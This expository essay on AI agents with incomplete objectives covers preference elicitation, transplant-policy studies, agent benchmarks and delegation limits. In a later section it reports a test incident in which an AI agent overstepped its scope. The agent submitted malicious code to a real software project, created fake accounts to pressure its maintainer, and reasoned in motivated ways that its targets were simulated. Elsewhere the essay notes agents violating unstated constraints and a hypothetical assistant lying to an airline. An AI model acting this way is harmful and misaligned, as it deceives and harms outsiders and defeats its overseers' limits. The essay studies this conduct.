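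Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, drop this assumption and add a special action called "explore", which may reveal an action the agent didn't know. In chess, exploring corresponds to thinking. For a robot with more than twenty joints, it might mean trying combinations of small movements until one is useful.

Whether the agent can learn to act well depends on how likely exploration is to succeed. Suppose one good action remains undiscovered, and the chance of finding it on attempt t is 1/(t + 1)², which is 1/4 on the first attempt and 1/9 on the second. The probability that the agent still hasn't found it after t attempts is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)). That is 0.545 after ten attempts and 0.505 after a hundred, and it always stays above one half. No strategy can give the agent a better chance of finding the action, even if the agent knows that it exists and exactly how rewarding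 it is.

If the sum of these chances over an endless search is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal reward. If the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues' URMAX algorithm will eventually come close to the optimum. How long this takes depends on how quickly the sum grows. With a constant 10% chance on each attempt, 44 attempts reduce the probability of missing the action to below 1%.

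URMAX is optimistic in that it treats any action it has not yet tried often enough as if it gave the highest possible reward, so it tries every action it discovers many times. Even with one state, one-step plans, rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula behind its guarantee requires about 64,000 trials of each action. This is a worst-case figure, but people would not want an assistant to learn about lying to airlines by doing it repeatedly.

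The agent also observes the reward for each action after taking it. An elicited utility function can't provide that reward for unlisted attributes. If the assistant's reward were the score for price, duration and stops, it would learn from 64,000 false bereavement claims only that lying gets cheap tickets.

### Learning new variables from an expert

An agent can avoid much of this trial and error if someone tells it what it has overlooked. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), the agent describes each state by a set of variables, much as an elicitor describes outcomes by attributes. It starts with only some of the variables and actions, and adds others with an expert's help.

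If the agent has been doing badly for some time, the expert names an action that would have been better, which may be one the agent didn't know about. The agent can also detect that its list of variables is too short. Suppose the expert recommends an action in the morning and advises against it in the afternoon, but the two situations look identical to the agent. The agent then asks the expert for a variable that differed between them. It asks a similar question when two states with the same description bring different rewards.

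This is a clever way to detect a missing attribute, but it works only if rewards are fixed and free of random error. With a real person, the difference might come from a missing attribute, a careless answer or a change of mind.

When the agent learns of a new variable, it keeps most of what it has learned. It assigns probabilities to theories about which variables affect which others. By default, it gives each old theory 90% of its previous probability and transfers the other 10% to a version that includes the new variable. The probabilities of the old theories therefore keep their ratios, as in reverse Bayesianism. The agent also keeps its estimates of how good each state is until it has more experience. If the new variable were honesty, the agent would at first assume that honesty made no difference.

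Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on two simulated tasks. In Coffee Robot, a robot has to fetch coffee for its owner and preferably stay dry. The task has six yes-or-no variables and four actions, but the agent started with only one variable (whether the owner has coffee) and one action (moving). In Factory, an agent shapes, paints and joins parts to make products of the quality that customers demand. Factory has 774,144 combinations of state and action, and the agent initially assumed that only joining the parts mattered.

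On average over 50 runs of Coffee Robot and 20 of Factory, the agent learned to act optimally. A version that discarded what it had learned each time it made a discovery took longer. The tests also varied how much poor performance the expert would tolerate. The most tolerant expert in Coffee Robot never told the robot that it could fetch an umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough and staying dry added little reward.

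These are good results for an agent that starts with so little, but the expert knows every relevant variable and the true value of every action, and never makes a mistake. Only the agent fails to foresee the unforeseen factors. The expert is like the researchers who showed MBA students a master list, except that the expert's list has no gaps. A traveller could partly fill the expert's role by objecting to the bereavement claim, but would first have to find out about it.

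### Who supplies the value of a new outcome

The theory of belief revision is useful but unfinished. Reverse Bayesianism is a reasonable starting point when a discovery adds a possibility that has no bearing on the old ones, but Mahtani's coin example shows that somebody has to check whether that condition holds. An agent can also be cautious about the unknown in general and act on that caution consistently. Once an unknown outcome has been described, the agent also needs to find out how good it is.

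Asking may take little effort. If the discovery is a new outcome and the old preferences stay the same, the elicitor can place it on the existing scale with one standard gamble. If it is a new attribute that doesn't affect the trade-offs between the old ones, two gambles are enough, as they were for the dishonest tickets. If it does affect them, as language difficulty does at the cinema, the elicitor has to repeat some of the original questions.

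Sometimes the person can't say how much they would value an outcome. Hammond discusses what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as having a child or emigrating, which teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and may change what they want. A standard gamble on such an outcome measures the person's guess about how much they would value it. A traveller who has never replaced a meeting with a video call may also be guessing, though most of a travel assistant's discoveries are less profound.

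The alternative is a learned judgement, such as a language model's estimate of what the traveller would say. This could serve as Hammond's v₁, and it would probably be right about the funeral. But a search through thousands of plans favours the ones the model overrates, so its estimates are safer for deciding which plans to show the traveller than for acting without asking.

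## Heart transplant policy: scores on a fixed list and reasons in words

A language model's estimate can stand in for a person's answer only if it is close to what that person would have said. A study of heart transplants offers a small test, because some participants answered questions about a fixed list of attributes and explained their answers in writing. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) fitted a utility function to the answers and compared its predictions with those of language models that were also given the explanations.

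### Six outcomes and forty questions

In the United States, more than 100,000 people are waiting for an organ. The current rules sort heart patients into six levels of urgency, but officials are considering a weighted score like the one they already use for lungs. To set the weights for lungs, they asked people which patient attributes, such as blood type or distance, should matter more if all else were equal. Zilberstein and colleagues think this confuses means with ends, because someone who wants fewer deaths may not know how much blood type should count. They therefore asked their own participants to compare the results of whole policies, which they described using six attributes.

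The table shows the range of each attribute in the questions and its average weight. The last two columns give simulated results for the current policy and for a new one that the researchers optimised for those weights.

| | Range | Weight | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
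| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Miles a heart travels | 0 to 1,000 | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

Each question showed two outcomes side by side. In one example, option B had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year than option A and gained 0.7 more life years per donor, but 55 fewer patients from disadvantaged communities received a heart. The participant could choose either option or answer that they were too close to call.

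Every answer rules out some weights. Suppose there were only two attributes, life years with weight w and survival with weight 1 − w. If a participant chooses an option that is better on life years by 0.2 of the range and worse on survival by 0.3, then 0.2w must be greater than 0.3(1 − w), so w is above 0.6. If the participant rejects an option that is better on life years by only 0.1 and worse on survival by 0.3, then w is below 0.75.

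After up to 30 questions of this kind, the program switches to a method that limits the expected number of further questions. It starts with millions of hypothetical outcomes, scaled so that the squares of their six levels add up to 1. Among these, a person's favourite is the one whose levels are proportional to that person's weights, so finding it also finds the weights. The program has the person rank a small random sample, rules out other outcomes that cannot be the favourite, and repeats.

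This works only if the utility function is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the attribute levels. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if they assumed only that higher levels are better, the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of attributes. But a simple form may be wrong, and *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which draws on interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation, warns that a model with the wrong form can be less accurate and lose people's trust.

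The researchers circulated the survey in academic communities. The 26 people who finished it answered 39.8 questions on average, and another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3. More than half of those who finished had doctorates. The average weights show that the method works on real people, but with this sample they are a poor guide to what the American public wants.

### Ten further questions

Each participant then answered ten random questions that the program hadn't used for fitting. The participants' own utility functions predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call".

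The figure rises to 91.2% if a prediction counts as correct whenever the function scores the chosen option no more than 0.1 below the other. This standard is generous, because with the average weights, option B in the example above scores about 0.08 higher than option A. Any of the three possible answers would therefore count as correct, even though the options differ by 692 deaths a year.

### What thirteen people's reasons added

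Thirteen of the 26 participants had explained at least one answer. For each of them, three language models predicted the ten further answers from the earlier questions, answers and explanations. In a second version, the models also received the linear function's weights and its prediction. A third version used the linear function alone when its scores for the options differed by more than 0.1, and otherwise used the second version.

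| | Answers and reasons | Linear function added | Model for close cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6-luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

On the same questions, the linear function alone was right 82.3% of the time.

Of the 130 answers (ten from each of 13 people), the linear function got 107 right and the best language model method got 103. Suppose the linear function alone was right on 12 answers and the language model alone was right on 8. Twenty fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about half the time. On the same assumption, a rough 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 10 percentage points in favor of the linear function to 4 in favor of the language model. The interval should be wider because answers from the same person are related. The results are evidence against a large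 benefit from these written reasons, but they can't show which method is better.

The thirteen participants may also have been unusually easy to predict. The linear function was right on only about 69% of the other participants' answers, and Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that people who wrote explanations were more engaged. The prompt may also have lowered the language models' accuracy. It gave each option's advantage on every attribute as a share of the range and told the models to infer the participant's weights, which is close to asking them to fit a linear function without a calculator.

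The main limitation for the question of unlisted outcomes is that the options in the ten further questions differed only in the six listed attributes. A participant might have written that patients deserve to know why someone else got the heart. Although a language model can read this reason and a linear function can't, the reason wouldn't help predict any of the answers. The comparison therefore tests whether written reasons predict answers better than weights when only listed attributes vary, which is where written reasons have the least to add.

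### When six attributes are enough

The fixed list seems adequate for choosing between allocation policies. A policy in the simulator can only decide which patient gets each heart, and the patient must have a compatible blood type and be within 1,000 nautical miles. Clinical experts helped choose the attributes with these decisions in mind, and officials would review any new policy before adopting it.

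Zilberstein and colleagues trained their policy on data from January to March 2019 and tested it on the rest of the year. It achieved a utility of 0.441, compared with 0.308 for the current policy and 0.466 for the best possible policy, which was given future data. The new policy therefore closes 84% of the gap between the current policy and the best one. Zilberstein and colleagues instead report that it achieves 95% of the best possible utility, up from 66%, but these percentages depend on the zero of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every utility would raise the current policy's share from 66% to 89%, while the 84% figure would stay the same.

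About nine tenths of the improvement comes from life years. Survival on the waiting list has the second highest weight, but it hardly affects the choice because every policy in the test achieves between 87.3% and 87.6%. The current policy's 4.53 life years fall slightly outside the range in the questions, but this is harmless in this case because extending the straight line lowers the policy's utility by only 0.01.

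A more serious problem is that people react to a new policy in ways that can change its results. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, describe what happened after the 2018 rules gave high priority to patients with a balloon pump supporting the heart. The share of transplant patients who had been on such a pump rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. The pump can cause bleeding and other complications, and the concern is that some doctors chose it to move patients up the list. A clinician might answer that this sometimes corrects the rules, because doctors can recognize urgent cases that the rules miss. Either way, a simulator that replays the events of 2019 can't show how hospitals would respond to a policy that wasn't in use then.

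Lost trust is another such effect. Anagnostides and colleagues report that falling confidence in the system has led to a significant drop in registered donors. Trust isn't one of the six attributes, though a shortage of donors would eventually affect the transplant rates.

Officials can correct some of these effects if they notice them. The regional organisations that place organs may skip the queue when an organ is about to spoil, and they skipped it in 20% of allocations in 2024. After federal scrutiny, the rate fell to 9% by early 2026. A fixed list can therefore be good enough for a policy that people watch for years and can change. It's harder to rely on later correction for a travel assistant that lies to an airline and gets a ticket within a day.

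### Stating a preference or showing it

People can tell an agent what they want instead of using a list, but they may leave out something they care about. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, without saying that they also care about layovers, and gets one with an extremely long layover.

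The experiment compared written instructions with past choices as a basis for predicting new choices. In the United States, 267 people each made 13 choices between two lotteries. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent, with their earlier choices on the screen. They had good reason to write clear instructions, since an agent's decision could determine their bonus. They then made 13 new, similar choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 predicted once from the earlier choices and once from the instructions.

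The predictions were right 74% of the time with a person's past choices, 71% with the instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two well-selected past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. But the results varied widely between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two did equally well for 27%.

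Most of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of writing the instructions. When Claude wrote them from a participant's 13 choices, predictions based on Claude's instructions were right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as the participants'.

People whose choices violated expected utility more often were especially hard to predict from their instructions. An example of a violation is preferring a certain 30 dollars to an 80% chance of 40 dollars, but a 20% chance of 40 dollars to a 25% chance of 30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so expected utility requires the same preference in both. Each additional violation of this kind lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for predictions from instructions and 2.6 for predictions from choices.

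Participants also had trouble telling which method worked better for them. When the two differed in accuracy, 56% chose to give the agent the more useful information, which isn't significantly better than guessing. If an agent is given both kinds of information, they may conflict. When they did, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49%.

These results favour choices, but all the options were gambles for money. A traveller can say in a few words that they object to lying, which their choices between honestly bought tickets would not show. They would have to think of lying first, though, and the objectives that the MBA students left out suggest that many people would not.

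### Language models that write the list

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used a language model to generate the attributes. The model wrote reasons for choosing each of many options over another, then condensed the reasons into ten named attributes. For films, these included emotional depth and historical authenticity. The method scored every option on each attribute and estimated a person's weights from 20 of their choices.

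The researchers tested it on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. The named attributes improved predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random combinations of the numbers that a language model uses to represent each option.

After each choice, the program also showed some participants three written guesses about their preferences, such as that they love suspense. One group could keep or delete each guess, which improved predictions by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no clear difference for films. Another group could change each guess on a five-step scale, which added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

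In every case, the participants preferred the summary of their tastes that reflected their corrections, even for the group of films where the corrections didn't improve predictions. Asking people to approve a description of their preferences is therefore a weak check on whether an agent will act as they want.

The method saves the analyst from writing the list, but the list is still fixed in advance because the method must start from a collection of typical options. A list based on ordinary flights would probably leave out honesty, as would a master list compiled from ticket buyers.

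### Answers that no single utility function fits

Some systems go further and let the language model judge the options from a written description of what the person wants. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of such a system. In the first, the model proposes weights, looks at the option that scores highest, and revises the weights. In the second, it runs a tournament, picking a winner from each of several small batches and then the best of those winners. The first version works very well when the person's own ranking fits a weighted sum, but the tournament is more reliable overall and doesn't require the model to assign any numbers.

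An agent that compares very different plans by expected utility needs numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the numbers language models give are consistent with one another. They gave the models a written description of a user's preferences and, using the same description each time, asked for a price in two ways. First they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. Then they showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to find the offers equally good.

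Suppose a model says that the user would pay up to $180 for room A, which costs $150, and up to $260 for room B, which costs $200. Room A then leaves the user $30 better off and room B $60, so the price of B could rise by $30 before the offers were equal. If the model is asked directly what change in B's price would make the offers equal and says that B would have to become $20 cheaper, that answer implies that room A is the better choice, while the first two imply that room B is.

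Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels to six language models, 15 times each. Each domain had three descriptions of a user, which made nine groups of questions. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each model's average answers. The function could give every item any value, so a poor fit couldn't be due to a missing attribute or a wrong independence assumption.

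For five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no single function fitted the answers in any of the nine groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, no single function fitted the answers in four of the groups. The best function was typically off by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, so the larger errors don't necessarily mean that hotels are harder to judge. In 2.1% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

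The errors for flights may be small enough to ignore in practice. People's answers also change with the wording of a question, and Ford and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about using a language model to answer an elicitor's questions on someone's behalf, since the resulting utility function could depend on which questions the elicitor asked.

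Consistent answers wouldn't be enough either. A model that valued every hotel room at exactly $100 for every user would pass the test perfectly.

### Preferences that form during the task

Even a person who states everything they want at the start may form new preferences while the agent is working. *ACCORD* (2026) is a benchmark that includes such "triggered" preferences, which form only when the agent brings up a relevant fact. In one example, a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes realises they want them when the agent mentions a shoe that has them. Asking "Is there anything else you want?" beforehand wouldn't have revealed this preference.

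The benchmark has 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. A language model plays the user and has instructions about when to reveal each preference. It reveals a triggered preference only if the agent mentions the specific feature, and deflects general questions. The user also has some preferences from the start but reveals them only when asked, is flexible on others, and will relax those that are impossible to satisfy.

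Five language models from 2025 or earlier played the agent, each with two kinds of prompt. In shopping, they satisfied 9% to 30% of the triggered preferences, compared with 71% to 84% of those the user would reveal if asked. In travel, they satisfied 20% to 66% of the triggered preferences. Several models did even worse on the impossible ones in travel, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model overall.

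Prompting the agent to consider its uncertainty about the user before each step did not consistently improve its performance. Part of the problem may be that the agents sent the user so few messages. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 23 actions per shopping task and sent only about two messages.

The scores measure whether the final purchase satisfies a preference, and an agent can satisfy a preference without eliciting it. In travel, one option in each category satisfies everything the user wants, so an agent that finds it by asking about other things also gets credit for the triggered preference. This may be one reason the travel scores are higher. The shopping scores are uncertain because the 100 tasks contain only about 35 triggered preferences in total.

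The last step is also easier in the simulation than with a real person. The benchmark's designers wrote each triggered preference in advance, so the simulation already specifies whether the user wants the new feature. A real shopper who hears about carbon-fibre plates may need to ask what they do, and may still be unsure whether they are worth another $80.

### Describing an outcome and valuing it

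Describing outcomes in words removes one problem with a fixed list. The travel assistant's program had no sensible entry for "stops" when a video call replaced the trip, but a language model can describe the call in a sentence and mention that the traveller will be home for dinner. The traveller can then understand the proposal and answer a question about it. A language model can also describe a lie, a private feed of synthetic posts or almost any other outcome an agent might bring about.

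A good description of the outcome is no evidence that a model can predict how this particular traveller would value it. If nine in ten travellers would refuse to make the false bereavement claim, a model that always predicts refusal is right 90% of the time without using any information about the individual. A useful test would therefore compare the model's predictions with and without the traveller's earlier answers, much as Ellis and Huang compared 71% and 74% with 65%.

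The test would also need outcomes that differ in something the earlier questions left out. In the transplant study, for example, researchers could fit the weights as before and then ask participants to compare two policies with the same six levels, only one of which lets patients see why they were passed over. The linear function would give both policies the same score, so any success in predicting the answers would have to come from the participants' written reasons or the model's general knowledge of people. This would require few changes to Zilberstein and colleagues' set-up, but far more than 13 participants.

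The estimates have to be more accurate when the options are closer in value. On the traveller's scale, an honest ticket is worth 0.50, the dishonest one 0.37 and the video call 1.25. If the assistant knows the value of the honest ticket, overrating the dishonest one by more than 0.13 leads to the wrong choice, but it can underrate the call by as much as 0.75 and still choose correctly. A model whose estimates were usually within 0.2 of the traveller's own would be good enough to recommend the call, but not to choose between the two tickets.

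## An AI agent that acted on people outside its test

An accurate estimate of what people would want is useful only if the agent acts on it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. During the test, some agents began to act against real people who had no part in it. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

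### What the task specified

Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

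The institute had turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses of these models. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models already trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

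If we write the task as a utility function, it has one attribute with two levels, getting the data or not getting it. Harm to outsiders is an unlisted attribute, like honesty in the travel example. But unlike the travel assistant, which ranked tickets by a formula, Mythos 5 read a task in words and worked out what to do. The institute was relying on the agent's training to supply whatever the words left out.

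### Replays with more information

Researchers at the institute later tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On a long task, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added, in up to 16 edits, that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so nothing it did could reach anyone.

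The researchers also used the edited summaries to ask the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. With about four edits, the model answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run.

An explicit instruction reduced attacks much more than any of these facts did. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. The rate might be lower if the instruction were in the original task, where a user would normally put it, instead of in a summary that was otherwise about how to carry out the attack.

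### A missing instruction or an ignored harm

Mythos 5 may have attacked because its objective did not include harm to outsiders. Or it may have learned a good enough idea of the harm in training but not acted on that idea during the task.

The 16 edits rule out a simple lack of information, but they don't distinguish between these two readings, because an agent whose objective has no term for harm will ignore any amount of evidence about harm. The explicit prohibition is a better test because it changes what the task requires. It cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, so the missing instruction mattered.

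The other models also lacked the instruction, but some of them behaved far better. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript and compared four models.

Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, and the other three models did so in 0% to 13%. All four models had the same gap in their task, so the gap can't explain this difference. It also can't explain the three runs in which Mythos 5 attacked despite the prohibition.

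The evidence therefore favours the second reading as an explanation of this model's behaviour, although fuller instructions would probably have prevented most of the attacks. The two readings also overlap, because any task described in words leaves out most harms, and whoever writes it depends on the model to act on what it knows.

On a more charitable reading, Mythos 5 gave weight to harming real people but took the maintainer for part of the exercise. In its reasoning during the incident, it did call its targets "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that this was an honest mistake, because the model's reasons for believing it were so poor. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave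 more of these invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task. They point out that every clearly invalid reason favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real and it's easier to find valid reasons for a true conclusion.

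When a model attacked in the replays, its written reasoning often didn't mention possible harm to real people or systems. Such harm came up in 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. This is a little like the MBA students' failure to think of objectives that they recognised on a master list. But the students had nothing to prompt them, whereas Mythos 5 had a summary that repeatedly described the maintainer as real.

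### Other models and other incidents

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each challenge specified an in-scope target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

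| | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

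GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mainly because it expected to fail, so it might behave worse where attacks are easier.

The low rates for the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. These models often suspected that the challenge was a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), while Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may have behaved well because they thought someone was checking. GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate might be different on the real internet.

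Models also seem more willing to finish an attack than to start one. When Järviniemi and colleagues gave other models the edited summary of Mythos 5's half-finished attack, five of them frequently continued it, even in cases where they said it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 did not. An agent that inherits a plan may assume it is already settled that the plan is acceptable.

The incident shows that such conduct is possible, and the replays show that it wasn't a one-off, but neither shows how common it is in ordinary work. In a cybersecurity challenge, the model is assigned to attack things and much of its environment is simulated, so it is easier than usual to mistake real people for simulated ones. The institute also lacked the details of the model's training that it would need to establish the cause.

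Anthropic describes four other incidents, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration error had connected it to the internet. These cases add less than their number suggests, because those agents' instructions contained a false statement, whereas the instructions for the institute's agents had a gap. Claude also reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other case as severe, which suggests that such incidents were rare.

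### Tasks with a missing goal, context or constraint

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied gaps in instructions more systematically in *AM-Bench* by creating them on purpose. They took 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a sales report, and prepared seven versions of each. One version had full instructions. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four agent programs, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs.

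The researchers scored completion and compliance separately, and counted a run as a success only if the agent finished the task and kept to all the constraints. They scored every run against the constraints in the full version, including any that the agent had not seen.

Unclear or missing goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. With unclear or missing context, the agents used about 66,600 more tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, without succeeding more often. Gaps in the constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0 points. Compliance was at most 100% to begin with, so the agents kept to the constraints in at most 27% of these runs, and their success rate was at most 27% too.

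Some of the constraints protected sensitive information. In the task about directory permissions, an agent that opened a forbidden source of credentials failed on compliance even if it set every permission correctly. In one version of a scheduling task, the researchers removed the rule against accessing restricted information from the request but left the agent the tools to access it.

The result shows how much these agents depended on someone writing the rule down. Even if it may seem unfair to mark an agent down for breaking a rule it never saw, this dependence matters because a person who writes instructions for an agent will leave out many rules that seem obvious. The researchers supplied tools that invited violations, so the 73 points don't estimate how often agents break unstated rules in ordinary use.

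Asking for clarification would help much more with missing goals than with missing constraints. To estimate this, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent had asked a question and replaced its result with the same agent's average result under full instructions. Suppose an agent asks a question in 10% of its runs and succeeds in 20% of those, but succeeds in 80% of runs with full instructions. Clarification would then raise its overall success rate by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 6 percentage points. By this estimate, clarification would have recovered unfinished work in the experiment but left most of the constraint violations in place.

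An agent probably notices a missing goal because it doesn't know what to produce, but it may not notice a missing constraint because it can finish the work without difficulty.

### When a question is necessary

An agent that asked about everything would be of little use, so it needs a rule for when to ask. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the agent should act if some action is acceptable under every set of preferences the person might have. If each possible set of preferences has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, the agent should ask. If the request is impossible to satisfy, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

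By this rule, an agent that thinks a cybersecurity challenge can't be solved within its scope should tell the testers and suggest a change. In the runs with faulty prompts, that would have been a good response and would have alerted the institute to its own error.

The rule works less well for the false bereavement fare. The dishonest ticket is cheaper and faster than the honest one and has fewer stops, so it is better however those three attributes are weighted. An assistant following the rule would therefore book it without asking. Li and colleagues' rule can handle any uncertainty about the listed preferences, but it needs a list of the possible preferences.

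The researchers tested four models on 4,320 problems about meetings, apartments and other allocations. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it should simply have acted. It erred on 14% of those problems and on under 1% of the problems that called for a question or a changed constraint. Claude 5 Sonnet's error rates were 22% and 4%, respectively.

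These models therefore asked too much, unlike the agents in AM-Bench, which asked too little about constraints. The results are compatible because Li and colleagues' problems openly state which preference or objective is uncertain. The models' tendency to intervene also depends on how the instructions are worded. On one set of paired problems, GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in a pair 77% of the time with the original instructions and 98% of the time when the instructions specified what a response should contain.

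### Authority that stops where the instructions stop

An agent's designers can also limit what it may do when its instructions are incomplete. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose that an agent should first turn a request into four explicit agreements, called contracts, that cover what the request means, what evidence the agent may rely on, what methods it may use and whose authority it has. A "closure gap" is the probability that one of these contracts is not specified well enough for the action in question.

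If the meaning is unclear, the agent should ask. If the evidence is out of date, it should look for better evidence. If it lacks authority, it should refer the decision to someone who has it, or do nothing. Thinking for longer helps only when all four agreements are clear but the agent hasn't found a good enough answer.

The agreements together define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions the agent may take without asking. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a company's AI travel agent must rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. Within those limits it may hold a fare and draft a notification. It must get approval before buying a ticket outside those limits, and it must refer any international trip to a person.

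When the agent is unsure whether an action satisfies all four agreements, it estimates the probability that it does and compares that with a threshold that rises with the severity of the action. If each agreement has an independent 95% chance of being satisfied, the combined probability is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. That might be enough to hold a fare that the agent can release later, but not to buy a nonrefundable ticket.

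An elicited utility function gives an unlisted harm no weight, so the agent may cause it. An envelope that lists permitted methods reverses this default, because the agent has to ask before using any other method. In the travel example, the list doesn't include lying to an airline or contacting strangers. But it also doesn't include replacing the trip with a video call, so the agent can only suggest the call.

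The exclusion depends on how precisely the permitted actions are described. If the list permits "hold a fare", an agent might falsely claim a bereavement to hold a bereavement fare, and regard the claim as part of that step. Steps that are acceptable separately can also be unacceptable together. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a person may draft payments and approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. The envelope therefore needs rules about sequences as well as single actions. An agent that invents long plans will produce sequences that nobody has considered.

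Armesto and Kolb's framework is untested, and they present its advantage over extra thinking as a hypothesis. The AISI incident suggests that a test should start with cases where the agent itself estimates whether an action is authorised, because motivated reasoning can raise that estimate above any threshold. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was part of the exercise, so it would presumably have judged the attack to be inside its envelope.

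### Values and judgement where instructions run out

OpenAI, by contrast, has moved towards fewer detailed rules. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that the models should serve what people value and that an instruction is ordinarily the clearest evidence of what they value. OpenAI kept firm boundaries and human oversight but dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

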